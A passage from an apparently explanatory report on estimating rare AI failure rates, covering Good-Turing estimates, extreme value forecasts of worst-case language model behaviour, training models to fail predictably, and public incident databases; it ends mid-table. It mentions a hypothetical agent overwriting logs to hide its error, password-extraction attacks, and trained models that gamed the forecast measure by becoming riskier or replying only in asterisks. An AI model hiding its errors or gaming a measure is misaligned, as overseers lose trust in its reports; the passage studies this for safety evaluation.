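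A minimum for the failure rate can disprove, but not support, a claim that the rate is low. Finding harmful answers with a total probability of 4 in 10 million doesn't show how many others remain. To show from the tree alone that the probability of harm is below one in a million, the search would have to check answers with a total probability of more than 99.9999%. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues still use ordinary sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires at least about three million clean answers to support a claim of one in a million.

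## What if the next serious failure is of a kind never recorded?

The methods so far rank incidents by severity alone. Suppose an agent deletes a bigger database than any agent has before, costing $3 million. That is a larger failure of a known kind, and the insurer can respond by raising its prices or requiring better backups. Now suppose an agent overwrites the logs that would have revealed its earlier error, and the company loses $200,000 tracing the damage. Added to the twenty recorded losses, this one would rank ninth of 21. Its size would not look unusual, even though the insurer had never priced or guarded against such a failure.

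A kind of failure that nobody has recorded may be one that people already fear or one that nobody has thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, draws a similar distinction and recommends that tests reach beyond well-documented risks. If the insurer can name a failure, it can check the record for it and calculate a bound. For failures it can't name, it must rely on how often new kinds have turned up so far.

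### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the insurer keeps recording incidents at the same rate and has 40 after five years. It sorts them by what led the agent to destroy the data and finds 18 kinds.

| Times the kind occurred | Number of kinds | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 |

The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by N, the number of recorded incidents. Here, 12 kinds were seen once in 40 incidents, so the estimate is 12/40, or 0.30. Alan Turing devised the method while working on the German Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

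*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) explains how to estimate the chance that the next incident is of a new kind by counting the incidents whose kind appears only once in the record. Here, that is 12 of the 40. If the incidents are exchangeable, each was equally likely to come last, so 12/40 estimates the chance that a fortieth incident is of a kind absent from the first 39. The insurer wants the chance for the forty-first, which is slightly lower because there is one more earlier incident it could match. Maurer shows that the estimate is too high by at most 1/N on average, where N is the number of incidents, which is 2.5 percentage points here.

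The same argument works for serious failures alone. If three of the 12 one-off incidents cost more than $1 million, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind and costs more than $1 million is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

Software testers use the estimate in a similar way. *STADS* (2018) treats each path that a test input takes through a program as a species and uses the chance of finding a new one as a measure of the remaining risk. If no error has appeared, the first input that triggers one will also reveal a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error. Most new species are harmless, so the true chance may be much lower.

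### How uncertain the estimate is

Chang and colleagues describe an approximate confidence interval that needs only the number of kinds seen once, f₁, and the number seen twice, f₂:

f₁/N ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂)/N

For the insurer, this gives 0.30 ± 0.22, or 8% to 52%. Replacing 1.96 with 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 48%. A bound based on the Poisson distribution is 49%. The Poisson bound is safer when no kind has occurred exactly once, because the estimate is then zero, just as the plain frequency is zero above the observed maximum. If no kind has occurred exactly twice either, the first interval contains only zero, while the Poisson upper bound is 3/N.

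Both intervals are approximations that work best for large samples. Guaranteed intervals exist, but Chang and colleagues note that the earliest one gives no information until the sample is well above 5,000. One of Maurer's bounds is usable with 40 incidents. It is based on the share of incidents that were the first of their kind when they occurred, which is 18 of the 40, or 45%. The chance of a new kind falls as the record grows, so this share tends to overstate the present chance. Adding a margin for luck of √((ln 20)/80), or 19 percentage points, gives an upper bound of 64%. The bound holds however many kinds exist and however common each one is, provided the incidents are independent draws from the same distribution.

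Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, warn that the estimate is fragile in small samples because it depends heavily on kinds seen once. In their worked example, a language model answers the same question 15 times. Three of the answers have a meaning that appears only once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, close to their assumed true value of 0.21. One more such answer would have made it 0.27. They propose pulling the estimate towards 0.5 when the sample is fragile, but with their settings the insurer's 0.30 could rise no higher than 0.305, a tiny change compared with the width of the interval.

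To forecast how many new kinds will appear, the Good-Toulmin formula extends the same idea. If t is the number of future incidents divided by N, the expected number of new kinds is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

For the next 20 incidents, t is 0.5 and the insurer should expect about five new kinds of failure. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable once t is above 1. For the next 80 incidents, t is 2 and the formula's estimate is minus 4,344 new kinds.

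### Named kinds that have never occurred

Suppose the insurer listed 20 feared causes before it started collecting incidents, such as an agent obeying malicious instructions hidden in a file, and none has occurred in 40 incidents. The rule of three puts a 95% upper bound on the probability of each cause at 3/40, or 7.5%. But the confidence that all 20 bounds hold at once may be below 95%.

The remedy is the same as for several candidate thresholds. The insurer divides its 5% error allowance by 20, which leaves 0.0025 for each kind and raises the bound on each to

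ln(1/0.0025)/N ≈ 6/N

which is 15% for 40 incidents. The cost of a longer list grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of kinds. A list of 50 would give 6.9/N. The allowance has to cover the whole list, including any kinds that did occur, because nobody knew in advance which ones would be missing.

If none of the 20 listed kinds of failure appears in a record of 40 incidents, the rule of three puts their combined probability at no more than 3/40, or 7.5% per incident, with 95% confidence. The rule applies to the whole list because "any failure on the list" is a single event that has happened zero times. Bounding each kind separately and adding the results would give 150%. Each separate bound allows for that kind being common but absent by luck, but if all 20 had been common, at least one would almost certainly have appeared in the record.

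No single kind of failure can be more likely than all kinds combined, so after a completely clean record every kind on the list is also below 3/N. The 6/N bound matters when some kinds have occurred and others have not. The insurer can plan to use 3/N if the whole list is clean and 6/N otherwise, and still have 95% confidence. If some kind has a true probability above 6/N, the insurer can be wrong only if such a kind is missing from the record, which has at most a 5% chance. If no kind does, the insurer can be wrong only if the record is clean even though the total probability is above 3/N, which also has at most a 5% chance.

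### The likeliest kind not yet seen

A 30% chance of a new kind could come from three unseen kinds with a 10% chance each or from 300 with a 0.1% chance each. The *maximum unseen probability* is the probability of the likeliest kind that has not yet appeared. We can bound it without knowing how many kinds exist if every incident belongs to exactly one kind. The probabilities then add up to one, so at most 1/u kinds can have a probability of u or more. Each of those is missing from N incidents with a chance of at most (1 − u)^N, so

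chance that any kind at or above u is missing ≤ (1 − u)^N / u

For 40 incidents, the right side equals 5% when u is 12.0%. The insurer can therefore be 95% confident that no unseen kind, named or unnamed, has a probability above 12.0%. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, reaches the same figure by a different method. The limit can't be much lower, because with nine kinds, each with a probability of 11.1%, 40 incidents would miss at least one about 8% of the time, more than the 5% allowed.

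Painsky gives an example from New Zealand, where health officials recorded 58 new cancers among Māori women and girls under 30 in one year. Of the 75 cancer types in the study, 38 did not occur. Adjusted for all 75 types, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.6% of cases for each missing type, while Painsky's formula gives 8.9%.

In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) study a different setting, in which each sampling unit can show several kinds or none, and the data record only whether each kind was present. For the insurer, a unit could be a customer, and the probability of a kind would be the share of customers it affects over the five years. These probabilities need not add up to one, so the previous argument fails. If 100,000 kinds of failure each affected 5% of customers,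 a sample of 200 customers would have a 97% chance of missing at least one kind. Colombi and colleagues prove that when the number of kinds is unlimited, no useful bound can be calculated from the sample size and confidence level alone.

However, such a world would be easy to recognise, because the average customer would suffer 5,000 kinds of failure. Their solution is to use the average number of kinds per unit. They first calculate an upper limit S on its true value. Then they score each unseen kind by its probability raised to a power r, so that the likeliest kinds dominate the total. The expected total is at most S times the largest possible value of x^(r−1) × (1 − x)^n, where n is the number of units. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most one time in 20. Applying it gives the bound

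(S/α)^(1/r) × ((r−1)/(n+r−1))^((r−1)/r) × (n/(n+r−1))^(n/r)

where α is the error allowance and r is ln(S/α) + ln n − ln ln n.

Suppose the insurer has 200 customers and an average of 0.2 kinds of failure per customer. If we allow a 1 in 100,000 chance of error for the first step, S is 0.42. With the rest of the 5% allowance, r is 5.8 and the bound is 2.9%. For comparison, the bound would be 1.5% for one named kind and 3.0% for each of 20 named kinds.

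Colombi and colleagues also turn the bound into a stopping rule. The user chooses the smallest probability that matters and keeps sampling until the bound falls below it. For a threshold of 1%, the insurer would need about 650 customers if the average stayed at 0.2. In simulations with 1,500 kinds, their rules missed almost none of the kinds above the threshold. A common rule from ecology, which stops when the estimated total probability of unseen kinds falls below 1%, sometimes stopped too early and in one case missed about 10% of them. It would also never stop if labelling errors turned 1% of observations into false new kinds. Mislabelled incidents would cause the same problem for an insurer using the Good-Turing estimate.

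The proof of their bound covers only a sample size fixed in advance, but the stopping rule ends sampling when the data look good enough. The simulated error rates still stayed within 5%. For the simpler setting with one kind per incident, *CITE* (2026), which presents a method for deciding how often to sample a language model's answers, proves a bound that holds simultaneously at every point during sampling. Once a kind has appeared, it can't become unseen again, so repeated checking adds few chances for error. With the full 5% allowance, its formula also gives 12.0% after 40 incidents.

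### What counts as a kind

All of these figures except the bounds on named kinds depend on how the insurer sorts its incidents, and the Good-Turing estimate depends on it most. Merging kinds can lower the estimate but never raise it. The estimate would be zero if the insurer sorted its 40 incidents into five broad causes with at least two incidents each, and 100% if it described the incidents in so much detail that each became its own kind.

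Real classifications vary widely in detail. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes one with seven domains and 24 subdomains, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) one with nine categories of harm and 69 subcategories. In *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), two researchers sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure modes and five categories. Each of the five categories contains several incidents, so at that level the estimated chance of a new kind of failure is zero. The researchers created the failure modes by merging similar labels after reading the incidents. Such a scheme fits the old incidents better than it will fit the next one, so the estimate is likely too low.

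*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also asks whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. Suppose all 12 incidents of the insurer's most common kind came from a single faulty update, and the insurer counted them as one. The record would then have 29 incidents and 13 kinds seen once, and the estimate would rise from 30% to 45%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect on 1,533 short recordings from movement sensors. They sorted the recordings into 14 activities, then divided these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gave 44 and then 78 states. Each division raised the estimated probability of states with too few examples. A still finer division put about 95% of the probability in states with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis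 code and took the match as a sign that the method is general. But a fine enough division would bring the percentage close to 100% in almost any data set, so the match may reflect the choice of categories.

Maurer avoids fixed categories by measuring how different two cases are and counting a case as new if it is further than a chosen distance from every earlier one. The estimated chance that the next case is new then falls as the chosen distance grows. An insurer could similarly choose two or three levels of detail before looking at the incidents and publish the estimate for each.

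### Kinds that did not exist before

The Good-Turing estimate covers unrecorded kinds of failure only if they could have occurred during the period of the record. A chatbot with no access to a company's files can't delete the company's database. Even a large collection of chatbot incidents would have given an insurer no information about that risk before developers connected the models to software tools. Older classifications may also hide the change. Kumar and colleagues require each entry in their registry to record how the agent caused the failure, which general incident databases leave optional or don't record explicitly.

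The insurer can look for signs that new kinds of failure are becoming possible. If the order of its 40 incidents were random, about 11 of the 18 kinds would appear for the first time in the first 20 incidents and about seven in the last 20. If 12 first appeared in the last 20, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The agents might have gained new abilities, or staff might have started to describe incidents in more detail. This check detects only changes that have already caused incidents. An insurer that knows its customers are about to give their agents new powers should therefore expect more new kinds than the estimate implies.

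## Can the observed failures forecast how bad the worst future one will be?

An insurer also wants to know how large its next record loss might be, but it can't estimate this from ranks alone. To estimate losses larger than any it has observed, it has to assume how quickly the exceedance probability falls as losses grow, and it has no data in that range to test the assumption.

Suppose the insurer wants to estimate the loss that only one incident in 1,000 exceeds. At eight incidents a year, such an incident happens about once in 125 years. The insurer could assume an exponential tail, in which the probability of exceeding a loss falls by the same factor with every extra $1 million, or a power-law tail, in which it falls by the same factor with every doubling of the loss. For either tail, it can use Weibull plotting positions to estimate the exceedance probabilities of its ten largest losses,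 from 1/21 for the largest to 10/21 for the tenth largest. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, against the loss for the exponential tail or the logarithm of the loss for the power law. It could also assume that the logarithms of the losses are normally distributed and fit a log-normal distribution to all twenty.

| Assumed tail | Loss exceeded by 1 in 20 | By 1 in 100 | By 1 in 1,000 |
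|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $2.1 million | $3.7 million | $6.0 million |
| Log-normal | $1.5 million | $3.8 million | $11 million |
| Power law | $2.5 million | $17 million | $260 million |

The three estimates are similar at one in 20, which the record covers, but at one in 1,000 the highest is over 40 times the lowest. The exponential line fits the ten points clearly worse than the power-law line, so the insurer might discard it. The remaining estimates at one in 1,000 would still be far apart, at $11 million for the log-normal and $260 million for the power law. The fitted log-normal distribution would produce a maximum of at least $2.4 million in about 37% of records of this length, so the observed maximum is no evidence against it. The power-law line follows the points closely, but its exceedance probability falls so slowly that the average loss would be infinite.

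### Three types of tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, narrows the choice. Its central result is that, as the number of independent draws from one distribution grows, the distribution of the largest draw, once shifted and rescaled, can approach only one of three types, if it converges at all.

| Type | Behaviour of the tail | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Falls faster than any power law | Exponential, normal, log-normal |
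| Fréchet | Falls like a power law | Pareto |
| Reverse Weibull | Ends at a finite limit | Uniform |

Despite its name, the last type has nothing to do with the Weibull plotting position.

A related result describes the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. For most common distributions, the chance that such an excess is greater than x approaches

(1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

which statisticians call the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale β stretches it, and the shape ξ determines the type. A positive ξ gives a power law, a negative ξ gives a tail that ends β/|ξ| above the threshold, and as ξ approaches zero the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/β).

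On a plot of the logarithm of the exceedance probability against the value, an exponential tail is a straight line. Other tails of the Gumbel type curve, but far enough out a straight line approximates them over some distance. A power-law tail gets flatter as values grow, and a tail with a finite limit drops steeply near that limit. Extending a straight line therefore makes sense only for the Gumbel type, and only when the data reach far enough into the tail. The theory doesn't give the sample size needed for that.

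### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, applies this idea to language models. A pass-or-fail evaluation with no failures leaves nothing to rank. However, the same query can produce different answers each time, and a query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues rank queries by that chance, which gives them a usable tail even when nothing has gone wrong. The forecast takes five steps:

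1. For each evaluation query, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and give the i-th highest of m the Weibull plotting position i/(m+1).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these positions as a function of the score.
5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which the line gives an exceedance probability of 1/n, and convert that score back into a probability.

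The score spreads out very small probabilities. It is −3.83 for a probability of 10^−20, −3.14 for 10^−10 and −2.44 for 10^−5, so each halving of the exponent adds 0.69. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 100%, so the line can never forecast a probability above 100%.

A straight line in this score means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line gives the worst query in 100 a probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 6 × 0.75², or about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 2,400. For ten million queries, the forecast would be 1.3%.

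The highest p in a deployment measures how easily the model fails, not how much harm a failure does. Jones and colleagues also use the fitted tail to forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers every query once, which is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p). This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a bad answer, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

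### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, the bad behaviour was giving dangerous technical information about 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. For four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, rather than of all harmful answers.

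The straight line's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). The average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 250) for a log-normal fit, which treats all the scores as normally distributed and so lets ordinary queries determine the tail. The straight line underestimated the worst probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

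The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Because the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. The forecasts came with no error margin to show which ones were badly wrong. Longer evaluations made the forecasts more accurate. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

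The advantage over the log-normal fit was larger for the share of queries above a chosen level when too few evaluation queries had reached that level to estimate the share by counting. The average error in those cases was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. In a separate test, models with different instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no evaluation prompt had given the bad choice a probability above 50%, the average error for the worst prompt was 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

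Measuring the probability of a particular answer takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this figure isn't comparable with 1.7 because a hundred samples can't measure probabilities far below 1%, so the scores covered a much narrower range.

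*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do such sampling with fewer samples. It uses importance sampling from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples per query than ordinary sampling. The paper also shows that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. When the researchers took the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, one Llama model complied with 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74%.

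Angell and colleagues fitted extreme value distributions to their estimates and reported accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. But they found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A forecast based on one set of wordings may therefore not hold for users who phrase the same requests differently.

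Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source in all these tests, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour after release or attackers adapt to the model. Their deployments were also at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, because they needed to know the true answer. Going from a thousand queries to billions spans about six orders of magnitude, which would extend the line twice as far.

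### Noise in the ten highest scores

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors of this forecast come from. They split the error, defined as the forecast score minus the highest score in deployment, into three parts:

error ≈ rank noise + curvature − missing rare inputs

Even if the tail were straight, rank noise would remain, because the true exceedance probabilities of the ten highest scores vary from one evaluation set to the next while their plotting positions are fixed. If the top score is unusually high for a set of that size, the fitted line tilts, and extrapolating it increases the resulting error.

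Schwarzer and Niekum measure this noise in units of the tail's slope. One unit is how much the score rises when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer. An error of +1 therefore means the forecast is as high as the expected worst score among 2.7 times as many queries.

With Weibull positions, rank noise makes forecasts too high on average. For a line through ten scores from a large evaluation, the average error is +0.79 when the deployment is ten times as large, +1.53 when it is 100 times as large and +2.26 when it is 1,000 times as large. In the middle case, the average forecast for 100,000 queries would be right for about 460,000. Jones and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts were too high more often than too low and that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. They don't state which plotting positions they used, but Schwarzer and Niekum found that the points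 on Jones and colleagues' published graph match the Weibull formula.

The bias has several causes. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how much each contributes for 44 evaluation inputs and 891 deployment inputs, the numbers in one of their experiments.

| Cause | Effect on the forecast, in slope units |
|---|---|
| The positions make the top scores look too common | +0.15 |
| The positions are too close together | +0.93 |
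| The line predicts log-probability from the score, then reverses | +0.50 |
| The line is read at exactly 1 in 891 | −0.58 |
| Total | +1.00 |

The first two effects come from the Weibull positions, which average each score's exceedance probability, while the line uses the logarithm of that probability. The logarithm of the average differs from the average logarithm by about 0.58 for the highest score but only about 0.05 for the tenth, so the line makes the score rise too quickly as inputs become rarer.

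The third effect comes from which variable the fit predicts. Unless the points lie exactly on a straight line, least squares gives one line for predicting log-probability from the score and another for predicting the score from log-probability. Jones and colleagues fit the first line and solve it for the score, which always makes the score rise more steeply than the second line would. The last effect lowers the forecast, because the worst of 891 inputs is on average rarer than one in 891 on the logarithmic scale.

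Gringorten's positions remove nearly all of the first two effects. The other two nearly cancel, leaving an average error of −0.18. Over 49 combinations of line length and deployment size, the bias ranged from −0.42 to +0.20 with Gringorten's positions and from −0.07 to +3.11 with Weibull's. Gringorten's formula is therefore better for this purpose.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that no fixed set of plotting positions can remove the bias of Jones and colleagues' forecast for every number of fitted scores, although each number has an exact correction. Predicting the score from log-probability, with the average logarithm as the plotting position, removes the bias for any number of scores.

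But bias accounts for only a small part of the error. With 44 and 891 inputs, the average squared error with Weibull positions is 10.4, of which bias contributes 1.0. A typical error is about 3.2 slope units, equivalent to mistaking the worst of 891 inputs for the worst of about 22,000 or of about 36. The exact corrections reduce the average squared error to about 7. No method that uses only the ten highest scores, and adjusts in the usual way when the scores shift or stretch, can reduce it below 5.1. For a much better forecast, an evaluator needs additional data more than a better plotting position.

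### Curved tails and missing inputs

The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail of the model's score distribution. A straight-line forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because the scores then rise more and more slowly as inputs become rarer, and too low if the tail is heavier. Fitting more than ten scores reduces the noise, but it also includes lower scores, where the slope may be different.

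Schwarzer and Niekum looked for curvature in real data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. One of their scores was the probability that a small Qwen model would begin its answer with an offensive word. They forecast deployments ten times as large as the evaluation. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average forecast was 2.5 slope units too low. With 5,000 it was 0.4 too high, and with 25,000 it was 3.4 too high. They suspect that scores like this one approach a ceiling, while the fitted line continues past it. An evaluator who measured the bias with 1,000 prompts and raised later forecasts to correct for it would have made the forecasts from 5,000 and 25,000 prompts worse.

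The third term applies when deployment includes a rare kind of high-risk input that the evaluation missed. If that kind makes up a share r of all inputs, the chance that an evaluation of m inputs contains none of them while a deployment of n contains at least one is

(1 − r)^m × [1 − (1 − r)^n]

If a kind of query appears once in 10,000 queries, there is about a 90% chance that an evaluation of 1,000 queries misses it and a deployment of 100,000 includes it. When that happens, all ten points on the line come from ordinary queries, and they may fit it perfectly. But the forecast is only for the worst ordinary query, and the worst query in deployment is of a kind that the evaluator has never scored. A generalized Pareto fit has the same problem because it uses the same scores.

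The Good-Turing estimate offers some warning, since it gives the chance that the next input is of an unseen kind, but it can't show how dangerous that kind would be. The upward bias of the Weibull positions isn't a reliable safety margin either, because its size is unrelated to the risk of the missing inputs.

### Forecasts for eleven models

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on eleven language models, using 85,601 real prompts labeled as toxic in the WildChat collection. The score was again the probability of an offensive first word. For each model, they repeatedly drew 44 prompts at random, forecast the worst score in larger random sets and took the median error over 200 repetitions. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.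 The error did not steadily rise or fall with model size. In the Gemma family, for example, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These factors overstate the typical error because they come from the deployment size at which each forecast did worst. An evaluation of 44 prompts is very small, and the first word of an answer is a crude measure of harm. Even so, chance alone is very unlikely to explain why the median forecast was too low for every model, because the Weibull positions raise forecasts.

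Jones and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were too low only about a third of the time, possibly because their queries were all variations on one request, written by the same model. Real users send many kinds of prompt, so a small sample is more likely to miss the riskiest kind. Replaying past user conversations would make the evaluation more like real use, but a small sample could still miss rare kinds of prompt.

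### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecasting formula can recover information about inputs that is missing from the evaluation. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its scores on ordinary inputs help predict its scores on rare ones. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They extend the usual line from the evaluation set to predict the highest scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the prediction error.

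A model could also make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous. If the forecast is too low, for example, the model can correct it by raising the risk on ordinary inputs. The main version of the method prevents this by applying each score's contribution to the training signal only when that contribution would lower the score. In an early experiment without this restriction, the average squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

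In one of the two main experiments, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards without changing the model, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. The highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

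The other experiment used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps, which appeared in about 0.15% of layouts. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15, so the method did not have the advantage it had in the password game. With a further correction to each forecast, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

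A model can also learn to satisfy the measure used in this training without becoming safer, as happened in the first runs on real prompts. All 12 runs made the forecast more accurate, and the probability of an offensive first word became extremely small. When Schwarzer and Niekum examined models from three of the runs, none could give a usable reply to any of 16 ordinary prompts, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A model that always begins with asterisks never begins with an offensive word, so its failures are easy to forecast. The training penalised changes to the model's normal behaviour, but at a different point in the output from where the score was measured.

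A gentler version of the training, with the penalty in the right place, avoided the collapse. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The squared forecast error on real prompts fell by a factor of 3.2, a much smaller reduction than in the password game.

Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. Their password score covered only the first token of an answer, so they searched 8,064 longer answers for leaks. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where it appeared only later in the answer, while the trained model leaked it in none. This is good evidence that training didn't just move the leaks to later in the answer, where the score would miss them. The check doesn't cover kinds of attack absent from training, and the method requires examples of the rare inputs before it can make their effects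 predictable. A developer who already has such examples could also add them to the evaluation.

### When counting beats a fitted tail

Fitting a tail is useful only if it requires less data than counting failures. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how many observations each method needs to estimate a probability to within 10% with 95% confidence.

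Counting takes roughly 480/p observations to estimate a probability p, or 480 million when p is one in a million. If the analyst knows that the distribution is exponential and needs to estimate only its rate, the formula for that case gives about 150,000. This number is so much smaller because the value of every observation helps to determine the rate, whereas counting uses only whether each observation crossed the threshold.

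Extreme value methods assume less about the distribution, but most of the reduction in required observations disappears. Ahn and colleagues generated data from a generalized Pareto distribution with a power-law tail and fitted the same type of distribution to it. Even with the correct type, fitting required more observations than counting did when the probability was about one in a million or higher. They then generated data from a distribution whose tail only approaches the generalized Pareto form. Even with more than a billion observations, no threshold they tried gave an estimate within 10% of the true one-in-a-million probability.

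Assuming the wrong type of distribution causes an error much larger than 10%. In one of their examples, the data have a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. The chance of a value above 16.3 is about 4 in a million under a normal distribution and about 1,000 times higher under a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data.

These findings don't refute the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who wanted the right order of magnitude rather than 10% accuracy and used a different tail type and fitting method. But Ahn and colleagues' comparison matters for an evaluator who can choose how to spend a testing budget. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by counting takes about 4.8 million trials, which may be feasible for a language model, and requires no assumption about the tail. The insurer has only twenty incidents, which are too few to estimate the rate of losses above $10 million by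 counting or to fit their tail reliably.

Michelucci and Venturini (2025), in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*, are more optimistic about extreme value methods. They argue that developers judge prediction models by their average error, which can hide rare but disastrous mistakes. In their main example, they fitted straight lines to simulated data that followed a curve, and the average error was 6.97. They then fitted an extreme value distribution to the largest error in each set of 50 predictions. Its 95th percentile was 27.4, about four times the average error.

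The example is an easy case for the method, however. Michelucci and Venturini had 10,000 sets of predictions, so about 500 of the largest errors lay above the 95% point, and they could have found that point by counting. The simulated data were also strictly bounded, so the errors could not grow indefinitely. Even so, a second fit, to errors above a threshold of 15, conflicts with the first. Its shape of −0.43 and scale of 3.57 imply that no error can exceed 15 + 3.57/0.43, or 23.3, but under the first fit, one set in twenty should contain an error above 27.4.

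Michelucci and Venturini treat a negative shape parameter as a sign that errors have an upper limit, but the location of that limit can be very uncertain. For a more flexible model, gradient boosting, they estimate the shape parameter at −0.065, with a 95% interval from −0.102 to −0.001. If the other two parameters stay at their estimates, this interval implies that the largest possible error could be anywhere from about 11 to over 400.

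A limit known from outside the data is much more useful. The insurer can create one by writing contracts that pay at most $10 million per incident, which fixes its largest payment however heavy the tail of its customers' losses. The fitted tails still give very different estimates of how often incidents will reach the cap, from one in 65 for the power law to one in 58,000 for the exponential. The insurer can instead use the zero-failure bound, which doesn't assume any type of tail. Because none of the twenty incidents caused a loss above $10 million, the insurer can be 95% confident that at most 13.9% of incidents will reach the cap.

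## Do public AI incident databases meet the assumptions?

The hypothetical insurer has a loss figure for every incident and one rule for what counts as an incident. Anyone estimating failure rates from public data has to use records that other people compiled, mostly from the news. Two of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).

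### How incidents enter the databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and most submissions are news articles. Human editors decide which reports describe the same incident and give each incident a number. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, gives the number of reports as of May 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 109 incidents added in the three months before May and 148 from May to July, which brought the highest incident number to 1,618. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that 123 named contributors made 84% of all submissions.

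The OECD monitor is largely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service groups articles into events, and language models label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. Another model uses three of the articles to write a summary and assign a severity. The OECD's *AIM* held about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026, roughly 2,600 more than in mid-September, or about 33 more a day.

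Many of these entries don't belong in a record of failures, so an analyst has to remove them before calculating a failure rate. When the monitor had 14,530 entries earlier in 2026, 5,312 of them (37%) were hazards, in which no harm had yet occurred. The hazards from early December include warnings about AI from Bill Gates and the head of MI6, the British intelligence service.

### What companies have to report

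*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) points out that voluntary databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. Reporting laws could supply better data, and the table shows the main ones as of late 2026.

| Law | Who reports what | Status |
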